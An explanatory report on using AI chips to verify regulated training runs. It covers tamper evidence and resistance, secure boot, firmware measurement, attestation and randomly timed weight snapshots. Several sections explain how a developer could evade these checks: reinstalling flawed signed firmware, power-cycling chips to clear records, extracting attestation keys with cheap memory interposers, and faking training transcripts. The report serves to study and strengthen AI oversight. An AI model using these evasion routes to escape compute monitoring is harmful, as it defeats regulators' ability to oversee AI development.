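# Tamper evidence and tamper resistance in AI chips held by regulated developers

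## What the two standards mean and which developers they are for

Companies train large AI models on AI chips, which are data-centre processors such as NVIDIA's H100 that do the arithmetic of training far faster than ordinary processors. In a training run, thousands of these chips work together for weeks or months, adjusting the numbers inside a model (its weights) to fit a body of data. More arithmetic has tended to produce more capable models, so some governments have used the amount of arithmetic to decide which developers must report to them. In the United States, Executive Order 14110 required developers to tell the federal government about any system trained with more than 10^26 operations (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025, *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*). A later order revoked it in January 2025. The European Union's AI Act attaches extra duties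 to general-purpose models trained with more than 10^25 operations.

Rules of this sort rest on the developers' own figures. Ansari (2026) found in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that none of the American, European and British arrangements had an independent technical means of checking the figure a developer declares, or of finding a run that it leaves out. One proposed remedy is to have the chips keep the record themselves. But the developer owns the chips, houses them in its own buildings and can take them apart, so they need defences against tampering. The designers could aim for tamper resistance, which means making interference so difficult that a firm cannot afford it, or for tamper evidence, which means making sure that an inspection would reveal interference. Tamper evidence requires less of the hardware but more of the inspectors and the law.

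### Evidence, resistance and response

Tampering here means changing a chip, its low-level code, its records or its housing so that its reports are no longer true. The entry *tampering* in the glossary of NIST, the US standards agency, is broader and covers any intentional but unauthorised act that modifies a system, its parts, its intended behaviour or its data. The person making the change usually works for the chip's owner, so a regulation would have to specify which changes owners are not authorised to make to their own property.

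The foil under the cap of a medicine bottle is an everyday example of tamper evidence, because anyone can tear it but nobody can easily put it back. The encyclopedia entry *Tamper Evidence* defines the property as an irreversible physical change that a later audit can observe, and O'Gara and colleagues add that an inspector should be able to notice the change quickly and cheaply. In a data centre with many chips, a trace that took a laboratory a week to find on each one would be nearly useless. Foil also does nothing for a patient who doesn't look at it, and tamper evidence on chips likewise offers no protection unless someone inspects them.

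Tamper resistance makes tampering slow and expensive but not impossible, just as a safe's thick steel slows down a burglar. O'Gara and colleagues call a measure tamper-resistant if it raises the cost of tampering beyond the budgets of some attackers but not all the relevant ones, and "tamper-proof" if no relevant attacker has the means to defeat it. (According to the encyclopedia entry, engineers tend to regard "tamper-proof" as an aspiration.) Whether a measure resists tampering therefore depends on the attacker's budget, and leading AI developers have very large budgets.

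A tamper-responsive device detects an intrusion and acts on it with no inspector present, like a cash box that sprays ink over the banknotes when a thief forces the lid. For chips, *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) describes automatic reactions that range from deleting secret data to permanent self-destruction. Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, expect tamper-evident enclosures to be faster and simpler to build than responsive ones, partly because they probably need neither a battery nor a self-destruct mechanism. False alarms are also more disruptive in a responsive enclosure, where they can interrupt a training run, than with a seal, where an accidental break prompts an inspection. O'Gara and colleagues point out that even a small rate of false alarms adds up across thousands of chips.

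### What a chip needs to keep a record

Four pieces of technology recur in every proposal.

A hash is a short, fixed-length fingerprint that a computer calculates from a file of any size. Changing one character of the file changes the fingerprint completely, and with a good hash function, nobody knows a practical way to build a second file with the same fingerprint. A regulator can therefore hold the hash of a file it has never seen and later check that the developer has handed over the right one. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) is an early and detailed design for monitoring training runs. It uses hashes this way so that the model's weights can stay with the developer until an inspector has reason to ask about them.

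A chip creates a digital signature by combining a message with a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can confirm that this key signed the message and that the message has not changed since. The signature does not guarantee that the message is true. A thief who copies the key out of the chip can sign false reports that pass the check.

Firmware is the low-level code that runs a chip's basic functions, and in most of these designs it would also do the logging. It suits logging better than ordinary software, which an owner can easily replace, because many chips will start only with firmware the manufacturer has signed.

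The root of trust is a small fixed part of the chip, with its own secret key, that checks the first piece of code to run. That code can then check the next piece, and so on. The H100 already has a root of trust. Ansari describes keys that NVIDIA fuses into the chip at manufacture, on which both the start-up check of the firmware and the chip's signed reports about itself depend. It was designed, however, to let customers share cloud hardware safely. O'Gara and colleagues observe that chip security has mostly meant protecting users from outsiders who want their secrets. A chip that reports to a regulator has to be designed on the assumption that the attacker might be the user, who has physical access to the chip.

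### A hidden run on 20,000 chips

A worked example makes the argument easier to test. Suppose a developer owns 100,000 AI chips, each capable of 10^15 operations a second, and the law obliges it to report any training run above 10^26 operations. It wants to carry out such a run without telling anyone, and it sets aside 20,000 chips for the purpose. Chips in a large run spend much of their time waiting for data and for one another, so assume that each achieves 40% of its capacity. Together they perform

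20,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 = 8 × 10^18 operations a second,

and they reach the threshold after

10^26 ÷ (8 × 10^18) = 1.25 × 10^7 seconds, or about 145 days.

The figures are illustrative but draw on published sources. Shavit uses 10^15 operations a second for an H100, O'Gara and colleagues describe leading developers as training on more than 100,000 H100s, and the threshold comes from the revoked American order. If newer chips were three times as fast, about 6,700 would do the same work in the same time. A longer training run would also require fewer chips. At the original speed, about 8,000 could reach the threshold in a year, while the whole fleet would need 29 days.

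To hide the run, a firm would need 20,000 chips, a fifth of its fleet, to produce false records or none for nearly five months. It might tell an inspector that a few dozen chips had failed or gone missing, but it could hardly claim that about so many.

The example leaves out tricks that stay within the letter of the rule. A developer might, for instance, enlarge an existing model in a run that falls just below the threshold, and Ansari lists several loopholes of this kind. Seals and signatures could not fix this, because the chips' reports would be accurate and the fault would lie in the rule.

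### The covert adversary

Security engineers call anyone who tries to defeat a mechanism an adversary, without implying hostility, and they design against particular assumptions about what the adversary wants. The assumption that matters most for a regulated developer comes from cryptography. *Security Against Covert Adversaries* (Aumann and Lindell, 2007) introduced the covert adversary, which will cheat in any way it can but does not want to get caught. The paper dealt with protocols in which parties who distrust one another compute something together. The covert adversary falls between the two assumptions cryptographers usually made, that a corrupted party would still follow the protocol (semi-honest) or that it would do anything at all (malicious). Protocols that hold up against malicious parties can be very inefficient.

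The survey *Verifiable Privacy-Preserving Computing* (2023) explains that honest parties then need only detect cheating with a given probability, rather than make it impossible, assuming the risk of a financial or reputational penalty is enough to deter it.

Shavit applied the idea to AI developers, assuming that a developer may well gain by breaking a training rule but will break it only if it can still appear compliant. Domestic regulators can enforce rules with civil and criminal penalties, and they already require companies in other fields to keep records that prove compliance. Shavit would treat a refusal to cooperate as a sign of guilt, as financial auditors do.

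The developer doesn't have to be honest for this to work. The executives in the example might hide the run if they were sure of getting away with it, so they must believe that discovery is likely enough, and the penalty severe enough, that the run isn't worth the risk. The deterrent therefore depends partly on inspections and prosecutions outside the chip, and it weakens if the firm comes to think that inspectors rarely visit or that prosecutors rarely win.

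Shavit accepts that an owner with unlimited access to a chip can undermine both its signed reports and its signed-firmware requirement. But most such attacks damage the chip in ways that Shavit expects to be almost impossible to hide from a later inspection, particularly if the chip is in tamper-evident packaging. Finding one damaged chip would be enough to expose the scheme. The argument depends heavily on this expectation, which is a general judgement about hardware attacks and is not based on experiments with AI chips.

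Petrie and Aarne also treat domestic developers as covert adversaries, and they describe in more detail how such a firm would behave. It would fear whistleblowers, so it would confine the scheme to a few trusted employees. If it expected random inspections, it would tamper in ways that are hard to see, or tamper with so few devices that it could report them as lost. It might also look for ambiguities in the rules, quietly rewire its clusters, or discover a firmware flaw or buy knowledge of one.

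The firmware flaw is a difficult case for anyone relying on tamper evidence. If inspectors discover it, the firm can say it didn't know about the flaw, and the enclosure around the chip will be intact because nobody opened it. An attack with a good excuse is almost as useful to a covert adversary as one that leaves no trace. Cryptographers addressed a version of this problem with what the 2023 survey calls public verifiability, which lets the party that detects cheating prove to outsiders who cheated, using a certificate that doesn't reveal anyone's private data. A regulator with a broken seal has no such certificate. It knows that somebody opened the box but must still show who did so and why.

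The assumption partly fits real AI companies, which have assets to seize, managers to prosecute and staff who may talk. But O'Gara and colleagues warn that covert evasion could bring significant economic or military advantages, so developers may be strongly motivated to attempt it. They conclude that regulators will probably want strong evidence that circumvention is sufficiently costly, which amounts to requiring tamper resistance. They also say that hardware mechanisms may be most valuable where legal remedies cannot be trusted. A domestic regulator with working courts can rely more on those remedies, and so can require somewhat less of the hardware.

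### Which standard for which developer

Aarne, Fist and Withers define three adversarial settings in *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), a report for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. In a minimally adversarial setting, attackers spend little and are very averse to discovery. In a covertly adversarial setting, they will spend substantial sums but still want to avoid getting caught. In an openly adversarial setting, they will spend very significant sums and do not care who finds out. Several later writers draw on these settings, and O'Gara and colleagues reproduce the definitions.

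The developer with 100,000 chips belongs in the covert setting because it has too much money, and too much to gain, for anyone to count on it spending little. In the scheme, spending and indifference rise together, so none of the descriptions fits a failing company with a small budget and nothing left to lose.

Aarne, Fist and Withers think that tamper-evident chips could be secure enough where occasional physical inspections are possible. They present this as a relatively feasible next step, and full tamper-proofing as a later goal that would make inspections less necessary. They estimate that leading firms would need between 18 months and four years of technical effort to make the hardware secure enough.

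Petrie and Aarne instead choose between the standards based on what the chip has to guarantee. Their proposal adds a small monitoring processor to each AI chip and puts a secure enclosure around it. They hold that a tamper-evident enclosure is enough to verify past use, because nobody could tamper with many devices without detection. A guarantee about future use also requires the enclosure to disable the chip before an attacker can get around the controls.

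In the running example, a regulator enforcing a reporting rule wants to know in June what the chips did between January and May. If it finds broken enclosures on some of the 20,000 chips, it knows that their records are worthless and that the firm has to explain why. It still doesn't know what the firm trained, so the law would have to punish the tampering itself. Now suppose the chips were instead meant to guarantee that the firm would never exceed 10^26 operations without a licence. The firm could decide that the model mattered more than its reputation, break every seal openly and start the run. The seals would show the tampering but wouldn't stop the run. The same company can be a covert adversary while it files its reports and an open one once it stops caring about being caught, so a guarantee about future behaviour has to hold even then.

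Ansari matches the standard to the adversary, using three tiers. The lowest tier is commercial firms that want to escape licensing costs or reporting duties. The next is well-resourced non-state groups in permissive jurisdictions, and the highest is nation states with semiconductor laboratories. Under this scheme, circumvention should cost firms and non-state groups more than compliance, while circumvention by states should be detectable.

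This looks like the reverse of what Petrie and Aarne recommend, since it is the firms that get the cost standard. Part of the difference lies in the attacks that Ansari has in mind. Ansari expects firms to work mainly through logic, by altering firmware where the start-up check is weak or by disguising one kind of computation as another, and existing techniques can in principle block much of that. States can cut into the silicon itself. Ansari thinks it economically implausible for even a state to do so to thousands of chips one at a time, and wants inspections that would find the marks. (States could also corrupt the chips during design or manufacture, which Ansari considers the more serious danger.)

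The cost of compliance is an odd yardstick for firms, though, because filing a report on a training run costs very little. The developer in the example could use secrecy to gain a lead over its rivals or avoid whatever duties the report would trigger, so a defence that cost only slightly more to defeat than a report costs to file would not deter it. The standard becomes reasonable if the cost of circumvention includes the penalty a firm can expect. But a firm is penalised only if somebody finds the tampering, so Ansari's test for firms also needs tamper evidence.

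*A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, a working paper on systems that do not rely on any chip both sides trust, takes a more distrustful approach. Its design uses guards, access controls and inspections to make sure devices are wired and installed correctly, and it does not allow seals or signing keys to be the only layer of defence. A domestic regulator is in a better position because it can compel answers and punish lies, but relying on one layer would still be unwise. If the firmware on those 20,000 chips was false before anyone closed the enclosures, every record will be wrong even though the seals are intact.

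## Secure boot and firmware measurement

Secure boot is a form of tamper resistance that lets a chip start up only with firmware signed by an approved party. Measurement provides tamper evidence by recording a cryptographic hash of whatever firmware the chip loads, so that an outsider can identify it later. The same small circuit often does both jobs.

Manufacturers keep most of their chip designs private, but the public specification of *Caliptra* describes both secure boot and firmware measurement in detail. Caliptra is an open design for a root of trust that any manufacturer can build into a data-centre processor. It comes from the CHIPS Alliance, an industry group that develops open chip designs.

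### From fixed code to running firmware

When the chip powers on, it first runs code from read-only memory. The manufacturer fixed this code in the silicon, so nobody can update it. Its main task is to check the next piece of code, which comes from storage that the chip's owner can rewrite.

The fixed code accepts only firmware signed with an approved key. Public keys take up a lot of room (one type that Caliptra supports, meant to withstand quantum computers, needs 2,592 bytes), so they come with the firmware, and the chip holds only a 48-byte hash that determines which keys are valid. The hash is stored in fuses, microscopic bits that can change from 0 to 1 but never back. If an owner replaces the manufacturer's key with its own, the hash no longer matches and the chip does not start.

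Other fuses mark keys that the manufacturer has withdrawn. Caliptra has room for four conventional keys, so a manufacturer that loses control of one can withdraw it and use the next.

The fixed code then checks the signature, which covers only the firmware package's short header. The header contains the hash of a table of contents, and the table contains the hash of each piece of firmware. An altered piece no longer matches its hash in the table, and changing the table to match would invalidate the signature. According to the boot-code volume of CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra* documents, signing only the header reduces the number of signature checks at each start. Once the package passes, the first piece of firmware runs and checks the next in the same way, and so on until the whole chip is running.

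Caliptra's own firmware needs signatures from both the manufacturer and the owner. A data centre can therefore control which updates it accepts, but it cannot run firmware it wrote itself unless the manufacturer also signs it.

However, the signature on a firmware version remains valid even after the manufacturer discovers a serious flaw in that version, so an owner could reinstall it to exploit the flaw. Rollback protection prevents this with a counter in the fuses. Each firmware package carries a security version number, and the chip does not run a package whose number is lower than the counter, even if its signature is valid. Because fuses change in only one direction, the owner cannot lower the counter.

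CHIPS Alliance requires the rollback counter to reach at least 64 and expects manufacturers to use it sparingly, so it will not go up with every release. A chip will still start the flawed version until someone raises its counter. Another fuse turns rollback protection off, for operators who prefer to manage old versions by other means, and the specification allows this change after the chip has left the factory. A developer could use that fuse to return to flawed firmware, but Caliptra includes the fuse's setting in the chip's measurements, so a regulator who checks them will see that the protection is off.

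### Why tamper evidence still needs secure boot

Secure boot stops unauthorized firmware from running, but it leaves no trace for an inspector to find. It is required even of a design meant only to reveal tampering, because software spreads so easily.

If the chips in the running example accept unsigned firmware, the developer can make them report falsely without opening them. One engineer can write a version that reports the chips as idle, and the tools the firm already uses to manage its cluster can install it on all 20,000 overnight. The inspector who comes in June will find every seal intact. If the developer instead had to open each chip, and opening, altering and closing one took two hours, the job would take 40,000 hours, or 250 people working full-time for a month. Any of them could tell someone about it, and the work would leave marks on every chip.

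Petrie and Aarne's requirements reflect this difference. Their design has to withstand non-invasive attacks, because those can scale to many devices, and it relies on tamper evidence only against invasive ones. Settling for tamper evidence therefore requires secure boot, which blocks the easy attack that leaves no marks. The firm is then left with slow physical work that an inspector has some chance of noticing.

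Measurement would, in principle, also record unsigned firmware. But the record is lost when the chip loses power, so a regulator would have to ask for it before then.

Petrie and Aarne warn that someone with physical access can sometimes make secure boot's start-up check pass when it should fail, if the chip isn't protected against such interference. CHIPS Alliance lists these attacks as a threat to Caliptra's signing keys and version numbers, and rates the skill they require as "proficient", one level below expert. The attacks need not damage the chip, so the visible damage that Shavit expects hardware attacks to leave would have to be on the enclosure that the attacker opened to reach it.

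### Recording what ran

Measurement starts from the same chain of firmware. Before one stage hands over to the next, it calculates the next stage's hash and adds it to a register, which is a small store inside the chip. Firmware cannot write to the register directly. It can only extend it, and the hardware calculates the new value as

new = H(old || measurement),

where H is the hash function, "old" is what the register already held, "measurement" is the hash of the stage about to run, and || means that the two are joined end to end. wolfSSL's *Caliptra*, an article from a company that sells cryptographic software, compares the effect to a ratchet, since nobody can erase a measurement without switching the power off.

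Suppose a chip starts in three stages: a loader, a logger that records the chip's activity, and a scheduler that hands out work. If their measurements are m1, m2 and m3 and the register begins at zero, it ends at

H(H(H(0 || m1) || m2) || m3).

A toy version with three-digit numbers shows how changing one measurement affects the later values. Instead of using a real hash, it multiplies the old value by 17, adds the measurement and keeps the last three digits. The genuine loader, logger and scheduler have the measurements 412, 305 and 778, and the developer installs an altered logger whose measurement is 306.

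| Stage added | Genuine logger | Altered logger |
|---|---|---|
| Loader | 17 × 0 + 412 = 412 | 17 × 0 + 412 = 412 |
| Logger | 17 × 412 + 305 = 7,309, keep 309 | 17 × 412 + 306 = 7,310, keep 310 |
| Scheduler | 17 × 309 + 778 = 6,031, keep 031 | 17 × 310 + 778 = 6,048, keep 048 |

The register ends at 048 instead of 031, although the scheduler is the same in both columns. The result would also change if the firmware were genuine but the scheduler loaded before the logger, in which case the register would end at 599. The final number is therefore enough to check every stage and the order in which they ran.

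The loader measured the altered logger before running it, so the logger could not keep itself out of the record. It could still submit a false measurement for the scheduler. In the toy version, submitting 761 instead of 778 would bring the register back to 031 and hide everything. This doesn't work with a real hash function. Caliptra's registers hold 384 bits, which allows about 4 × 10^115 values, and nobody knows a practical way to find a measurement that produces a chosen value.

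Caliptra has 32 of these registers, and some of them work in pairs. One register in a pair shows the firmware now running, and the other accumulates everything that has run since the chip last started from cold. Data centres need both because they often update firmware without restarting the machine. CHIPS Alliance gives the example of two chips that both run version C today. One went from A straight to C, and the other passed through B, which later turned out to have a flaw. A snapshot of the current firmware is the same on both chips, but the accumulated values differ:

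H(H(0 || A) || C) and H(H(H(0 || A) || B) || C).

To interpret the accumulated value, a regulator needs an ordered list of the versions. The developer can keep this list on an ordinary disk, because the regulator can detect edits by checking the list against the register. If the developer deletes version B, the regulator will apply the formula to A and C alone and get a value that does not match the register.

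The measurements also cover settings that would make tampering easier, such as whether engineers' debugging access is open. Opening that access on a finished chip makes Caliptra clear its secret keys, a modest tamper response in an otherwise passive design.

### Asking a chip what it is running

A register inside a chip is of no use to a regulator who cannot tell whether the figures it receives came from that chip. Attestation solves this with a challenge and a signed report. The regulator picks a fresh random number, called a nonce, and sends it to the chip. The chip signs the nonce and its measurements with its secret key and returns them. The regulator then checks four things:

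- that the manufacturer certified the key as belonging to a genuine chip;
- that the signature is valid;
- that the nonce is the one it has just sent, since otherwise the developer could replay a clean report from months ago;
- that the measurements match the reference values published for approved firmware.

Caliptra ties the signing key to the firmware as well as to the chip. Each chip has a unique secret that even its firmware cannot read. The chip combines this secret with the hash of the first firmware stage to produce a new key, then combines that key with the hash of the next stage to produce another. If the developer installs altered firmware, it therefore gets a different key from the genuine version's, and the certificate for that key contains the altered firmware's measurement.

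CHIPS Alliance describes how an outsider, such as a regulator, could check whether a chip has run flawed firmware version B. The outsider first checks the chip's identity, then the certificate for each firmware stage, and then replays the list of versions against the accumulated register. While running, version B might have corrupted other measurements in ordinary memory, but it could not have removed itself from the register or changed how version C later reported it. This is useful for a rule that relies on evidence, because the flawed firmware leaves a trace even after the firm replaces it with a good version.

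Even a perfect report covers only the firmware. It shows that the approved logger was in place, but the regulator needs the logs themselves to know what the chip computed.

### What NVIDIA's chips and Caliptra provide

NVIDIA's data-centre GPUs (its AI chips) already support attestation, which provides proof that a machine is genuine. *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (2025) traces this support to the Hopper generation, which includes the H100 and introduced confidential computing to NVIDIA's GPUs. Confidential computing protects data while a machine works on it. A bank, for example, can rent a cloud server without letting the cloud company read its records, and can use attestation to check the server before sending them.

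As of August 2026, NVIDIA offers three services for this purpose. One publishes reference values, one reports whether a chip's certificate is still valid, and one compares a chip's evidence with the reference values on the customer's behalf. The comparison service returns a signed token, which, according to NVIDIA's *GPU Claims*, includes the nonce and an overall result of true or false. Anyone can access the reference values. According to a page on the wiki of the IETF, an internet standards body, they cover GPU drivers and firmware, network cards, and the switches that connect GPUs. This coverage helps a regulator because a large training run depends on the network as much as on the chips.

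NVIDIA has also partly addressed old firmware. Its *Secure AI Compatibility Matrix* says that NVIDIA does not support downgrading to version 1.7.1 or earlier for operators who use the secure mode with Hopper firmware 1.8.0 or later. This does not establish that the chip blocks every old version, and a regulator would need to know whether it does.

NVIDIA advertises attestation "from a single GPU to a global fleet". Its *Attestation Examples* covers cases with one GPU or several, for both Hopper and the later Blackwell generation. The multi-GPU set-up in its *Attestation* guide is a single virtual machine whose GPUs share a switch. Intel runs a service that checks a server's main processor and GPUs together. It can take several GPUs in a batch, and it passes their evidence to NVIDIA for verification. If each server holds eight GPUs, software would have to collect evidence from 2,500 servers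 to check the 20,000 chips in the example and from 12,500 to check the whole fleet, which it can do without much trouble.

Attestation shows that the chips that replied are running approved firmware, but it gives no information about chips that nobody connected. The regulator needs its own inventory of chips and their keys to compare with the replies, so that it can detect missing chips.

The developer also has to switch the feature on. NVIDIA's instructions begin with the user creating a confidential virtual machine on a GPU that supports the mode. This suits a user who wants reassurance, but a developer training a model on its own chips doesn't need that reassurance. A rule that relied on these reports would have to require developers to run their chips in a mode that produces them.

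Caliptra gives a regulator more history than a single snapshot would, and anyone can inspect its design. At Hot Chips (2023), a conference for processor designers, the project's engineers explained that the hardware itself signs the registers, and that firmware can request a signature but cannot choose the key or alter the values. They named Microsoft, Google, AMD and NVIDIA as founding partners, but this does not show that any of them has put the design into a GPU. Ansari reports that Petrie and colleagues recommend Caliptra or OpenTitan, another open root of trust, for the monitoring processor in their proposal. Caliptra measures firmware and manages keys, but it does not count a training run's operations, so someone would still have to design the part that does.

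### Innocent mismatches

A chip can fail attestation even if no one has tampered with it. Some Hopper GPUs have a repair mechanism that permanently turns off a faulty section of memory so that the rest can keep working. The repair changes the chip's measurements, and older drivers did not recognise the change as legitimate, so attestation failed. NVIDIA issued an advisory explaining that these failures came from a reliability feature and did not indicate a security problem.

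A newer driver fixed this, but the episode shows how repairs can complicate enforcement. If such repairs affected 1% of the 100,000 chips in the example, 1,000 chips would fail attestation for an innocent reason, and a firm that had tampered with a few hundred chips could claim that repairs caused those failures too. To tell them apart, the regulator would need the manufacturer's repair records as well as the attestation reports.

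### When a good report is wrong

False alarms waste time, but a clean report from a tampered chip is worse for the regulator because it gives no reason to look further. A tampered chip can produce a clean report in several ways.

Secure boot accepts flawed firmware if the manufacturer signed it, and the firmware's measurement matches the reference value because the file is genuine. If the developer uses the flaw to change what the logger does while the chip is running, the measurement stays the same because the chip took it before the logger started. *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), a primer on AMD's technology for protecting cloud servers, states that attestation "proves what code was loaded, not that the code is correct."

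Measurement still has some value once the flaw becomes known, because a regulator that has kept its old reports can look up which chips ran the affected version and when. In the running example, the regulator might find that all 20,000 chips ran that version from January to May. That would justify an investigation, but the regulator would still have to show that this firm exploited the flaw, because every honest customer who had not yet updated would have the same entry.

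Whoever controls the manufacturer's signing key can approve firmware that reports falsely, and secure boot will let it run on every chip that trusts the key. A regulator with its own list of approved measurements could notice, because this firmware's measurement would not be on it. But NVIDIA signs the firmware, publishes the reference values and runs the service that compares them, so an intruder or dishonest insider with enough access inside the company could sign false firmware, publish a matching reference value and make the service accept it. *AMD SEV-SNP* lists similar assumptions about AMD: that it put no backdoor into the silicon, keeps its root keys safe, writes firmware without exploitable flaws and distributes authentic certificates.

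Some AI developers design their own chips. Google, for example, trains its Gemini models on processors it designed. When the regulated developer also signs the firmware, secure boot gives the regulator very little assurance, because the developer can sign whatever it likes. Petrie and Aarne propose that the chip accept an update only if enough parties, named in advance, have authorised it. If the regulator or an independent auditor were one of those parties, neither the manufacturer nor the developer could change the logger alone. This would delay updates, which matters when an update fixes a flaw that somebody is already exploiting.

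CHIPS Alliance states that Caliptra's accumulated register covers the period since the last cold start. Suppose the developer uses flawed firmware on its 20,000 chips from January to May, then installs a sound version in the first week of June, before the regulator's challenge arrives. If it updates the chips while they are running, the accumulated register shows both versions. If it switches the power off first, the registers reset to zero and the June report shows only the sound version.

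A regulator can narrow the gap by sending challenges at unpredictable times and allowing only minutes for a reply. The firm would then have to restart chips in the middle of its training run each time it wanted to appear compliant, and it would lose a lot of work by restarting 20,000 of them. The regulator could also treat a missed challenge as a violation, but data centres restart machines for ordinary reasons, and a rule that made every restart suspicious would produce many false alarms. The regulator is better off if earlier reports are already stored where powering off the chips does not affect them.

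SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (July 2026) reported on research led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden into a protocol that combines attestation with an encrypted connection. The protocol established what software was running but not which machine was at the other end, so a user could verify an honest server and still send data to a compromised one. The researchers tested seven ways of binding the attestation to the connection, and none prevented this.

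A developer with 80,000 untampered chips could use any of them to answer a challenge meant for a tampered one. The regulator is in a stronger position than a cloud customer, who usually accepts any genuine server, because it can address its challenge to a particular chip and accept only that chip's key. A report from any other chip would then have the wrong signature.

That defence fails if the developer has copied the key out of the chip. It can then sign any measurements it likes on an ordinary computer, together with the regulator's fresh nonce. If it signs the reference values, the report will pass all four of the regulator's checks, because the certificate, signature and nonce are also valid. Keysight (2025), a maker of electronic test equipment, notes that a verifier cannot tell that a compromised key signed a report.

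Physical attacks of this kind on servers have become cheap. In October 2025, SecurityWeek's *New Attack Targets DDR5 Memory to Steal Keys From Intel and AMD* reported that researchers at Purdue University and the Georgia Institute of Technology had extracted attestation keys from current servers with equipment costing under $1,000, and had shown that this also broke NVIDIA's GPU attestation. The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026) reported that a different team had used a device costing under $200 to let a server under an attacker's control pass as a trusted one. In response to the 2025 work, Intel and AMD said that these products are not designed to withstand physical attacks, and AMD said in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that it planned no fix.

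The vendors' exclusion of attacks that involve attaching equipment to the server is easier to defend for the products' original purpose, cloud computing. *AMD SEV-SNP* explains that the design treats the cloud company's software as untrusted but the company itself as a trusted holder of the physical machine. Few cloud customers worry that their provider will attach equipment to the server. When a regulated developer holds the machine, however, this is the attack that a regulator has most reason to consider.

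New hardware could fix the weakness, but *TEE Anchor* (2026) argues that waiting for robust fixes is unrealistic as of 2026. It proposes that the organisation operating a machine should vouch for it, because these attacks require someone to install a device on the machine. That is a sensible remedy for a customer choosing between cloud companies, but a regulator would be asking the developer to vouch for its own chips.

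How useful a stolen key is depends on what the regulator will accept. If it accepts a report from any genuine chip, the firm needs only one stolen key, which can sign any number of false reports. Keysight describes this as "break once, run everywhere". If the regulator has a register that ties each key to a particular machine, the firm must steal a key from each one. Even if the firm bought a new $1,000 device for each of 2,500 servers, the equipment would cost at most $2.5 million, a small sum for a company that owns 100,000 AI chips. The register therefore adds little expense, but it forces the firm's staff to tamper with 2,500 machines by hand, which takes time, involves more people and gives an inspector more places to find evidence of tampering.

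The manufacturer can revoke a leaked key's certificate once the leak is discovered, which is partly why NVIDIA runs a certificate-status service. Caliptra also lets an owner add fresh secret material to a new chip, so that a key stolen on the way from the factory becomes useless. This protects an honest owner from theft in the supply chain, but it doesn't help when the owner is the one stealing the key, which is the concern here.

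For Caliptra, CHIPS Alliance wants the fuses that hold the chip's secret to be shielded well enough that an attacker who cuts in to read them ruins the chip, because someone who extracts the secret without destroying the chip can silently impersonate it later. Caliptra does not otherwise promise to withstand attacks that cut into the package, so this protection depends on how well each manufacturer builds it. Even where the shielding works, a stolen key remains usable after the chip is destroyed. The developer could go on signing reports for a processor that no longer runs, and the regulator would find out only by sending someone to inspect it.

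## Signed logs of what the chip did

To enforce the 10^26 threshold, a regulator needs both proof of each chip's firmware and a log that shows when the chip was in use, which firmware it was running, how many operations it performed, and which declared training run the work belonged to.

AI chips already count many of their own operations. Ansari lists counters on the H100 for arithmetic, memory accesses and traffic between chips. The manufacturer built these counters for debugging, and O'Gara and colleagues note that users can reset them. A regulator would need counters that the owner cannot reset, and Ansari judges that such metering still needs research and development.

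Even an accurate count does not show what the work was for. Petrie and Aarne give the example of a firm that claims to spend 80% of its computing on running finished models and 20% on training, when the whole data centre is working on one large training run. In the running example, each of the 20,000 chips performs 5 × 10^21 operations for the hidden run, but a chip that spent those months answering users' questions could have the same count. Ansari reports that software can recognise training with 95% accuracy from signals such as power use and network traffic, but nobody has systematically tested it against a firm that disguises its work.

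### Snapshots at random times

Shavit proposes logging traces of the model itself. A large model does not fit in one chip's memory, so each chip in a training run holds a portion of the weights, called a shard, and updates it after every training step. The shard's exact values depend on all the data and settings used so far, so they can serve as a fingerprint of the run.

At random moments, the firmware briefly freezes the chip, copies the shard to the developer's storage and calculates the shard's hash. Only the hash goes into the log. The chip can keep the hash in memory that only the firmware can write to. Alternatively, it can sign the hash and send it to a server the regulator trusts, in which case it waits for an acknowledgement before resuming work. An inspector can later ask the developer for the shard behind any hash.

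The timing has to be random because a developer that knew the schedule could swap in innocent weights just beforehand. Shavit's calculations assume one snapshot per chip every ten days on average. At a rate of f snapshots a day, the chance that a chip takes at least one in T days is

1 − e^(−fT).

For a chip that works on the hidden run for 145 days, fT is 14.5, and the chance that it takes no snapshot is about one in two million. The whole run would leave about 290,000 hashes.

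Taking snapshots more often would slow training. The 20,000 chips together already take 2,000 snapshots a day, or one every 43 seconds. If each snapshot froze its chip for a second and all the others had to wait, the run would lose 2.3% of its time. Shavit therefore wants the lowest rate that still gives inspectors something to find.

The firmware also has to locate the weights, which different programs store in different parts of memory. Shavit suggests logging a copy of the program so that an inspector can later work out where they were stored. A harder problem is that the same chips also run other jobs, such as climate models. Shavit accepts that some chips would have to be exempt until there is a reliable way to distinguish these jobs from training. If the exemption covered a fifth of the fleet, the developer could put its hidden training run on those chips.

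### Matching a snapshot to a declared run

For each snapshot an inspector finds, the developer must supply a training transcript, which contains the settings, the training data in the order it was used, and checkpoints (copies of the whole model saved during training). In the example, no declared run would have produced the weights in the snapshots. The developer can hand over the real transcript and reveal the undeclared run, refuse and look guilty, or invent a transcript.

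To catch an invented one, the inspector repeats parts of the training. Starting from a checkpoint W_i, the inspector runs k training steps on the listed data and compares the result, W'_{i+k}, with the developer's own checkpoint for that point:

‖W_{i+k} − W'_{i+k}‖ < ε.

The left side is the distance between the two sets of weights, and ε is a small tolerance, needed because tiny hardware variations make even honest repetitions produce different weights. According to *OVIG* (2026), a paper on checking outsourced training, exact repetition is difficult in systems optimised for speed.

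The method comes from earlier work called Proof-of-Learning, and researchers have produced fake transcripts that pass its original test. Shavit's task is even harder, because the developer knows the real transcript and may be willing to spend more on a fake than it spent on the run. Shavit left finding a secure and efficient method as an open problem.

A developer might fake the record by claiming that a snapshot contained only the random numbers with which training begins, or by presenting one long run as several short ones, each starting where the previous one stopped. To make this harder, Shavit would require every run to begin with numbers that an inspector can reproduce from a known generator and a short seed. The firmware could also log a hash of the settings and data at the start, before the developer knows what weights they will produce. It is unclear how to log the data in advance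 for reinforcement learning, where the model may generate much of it during training.

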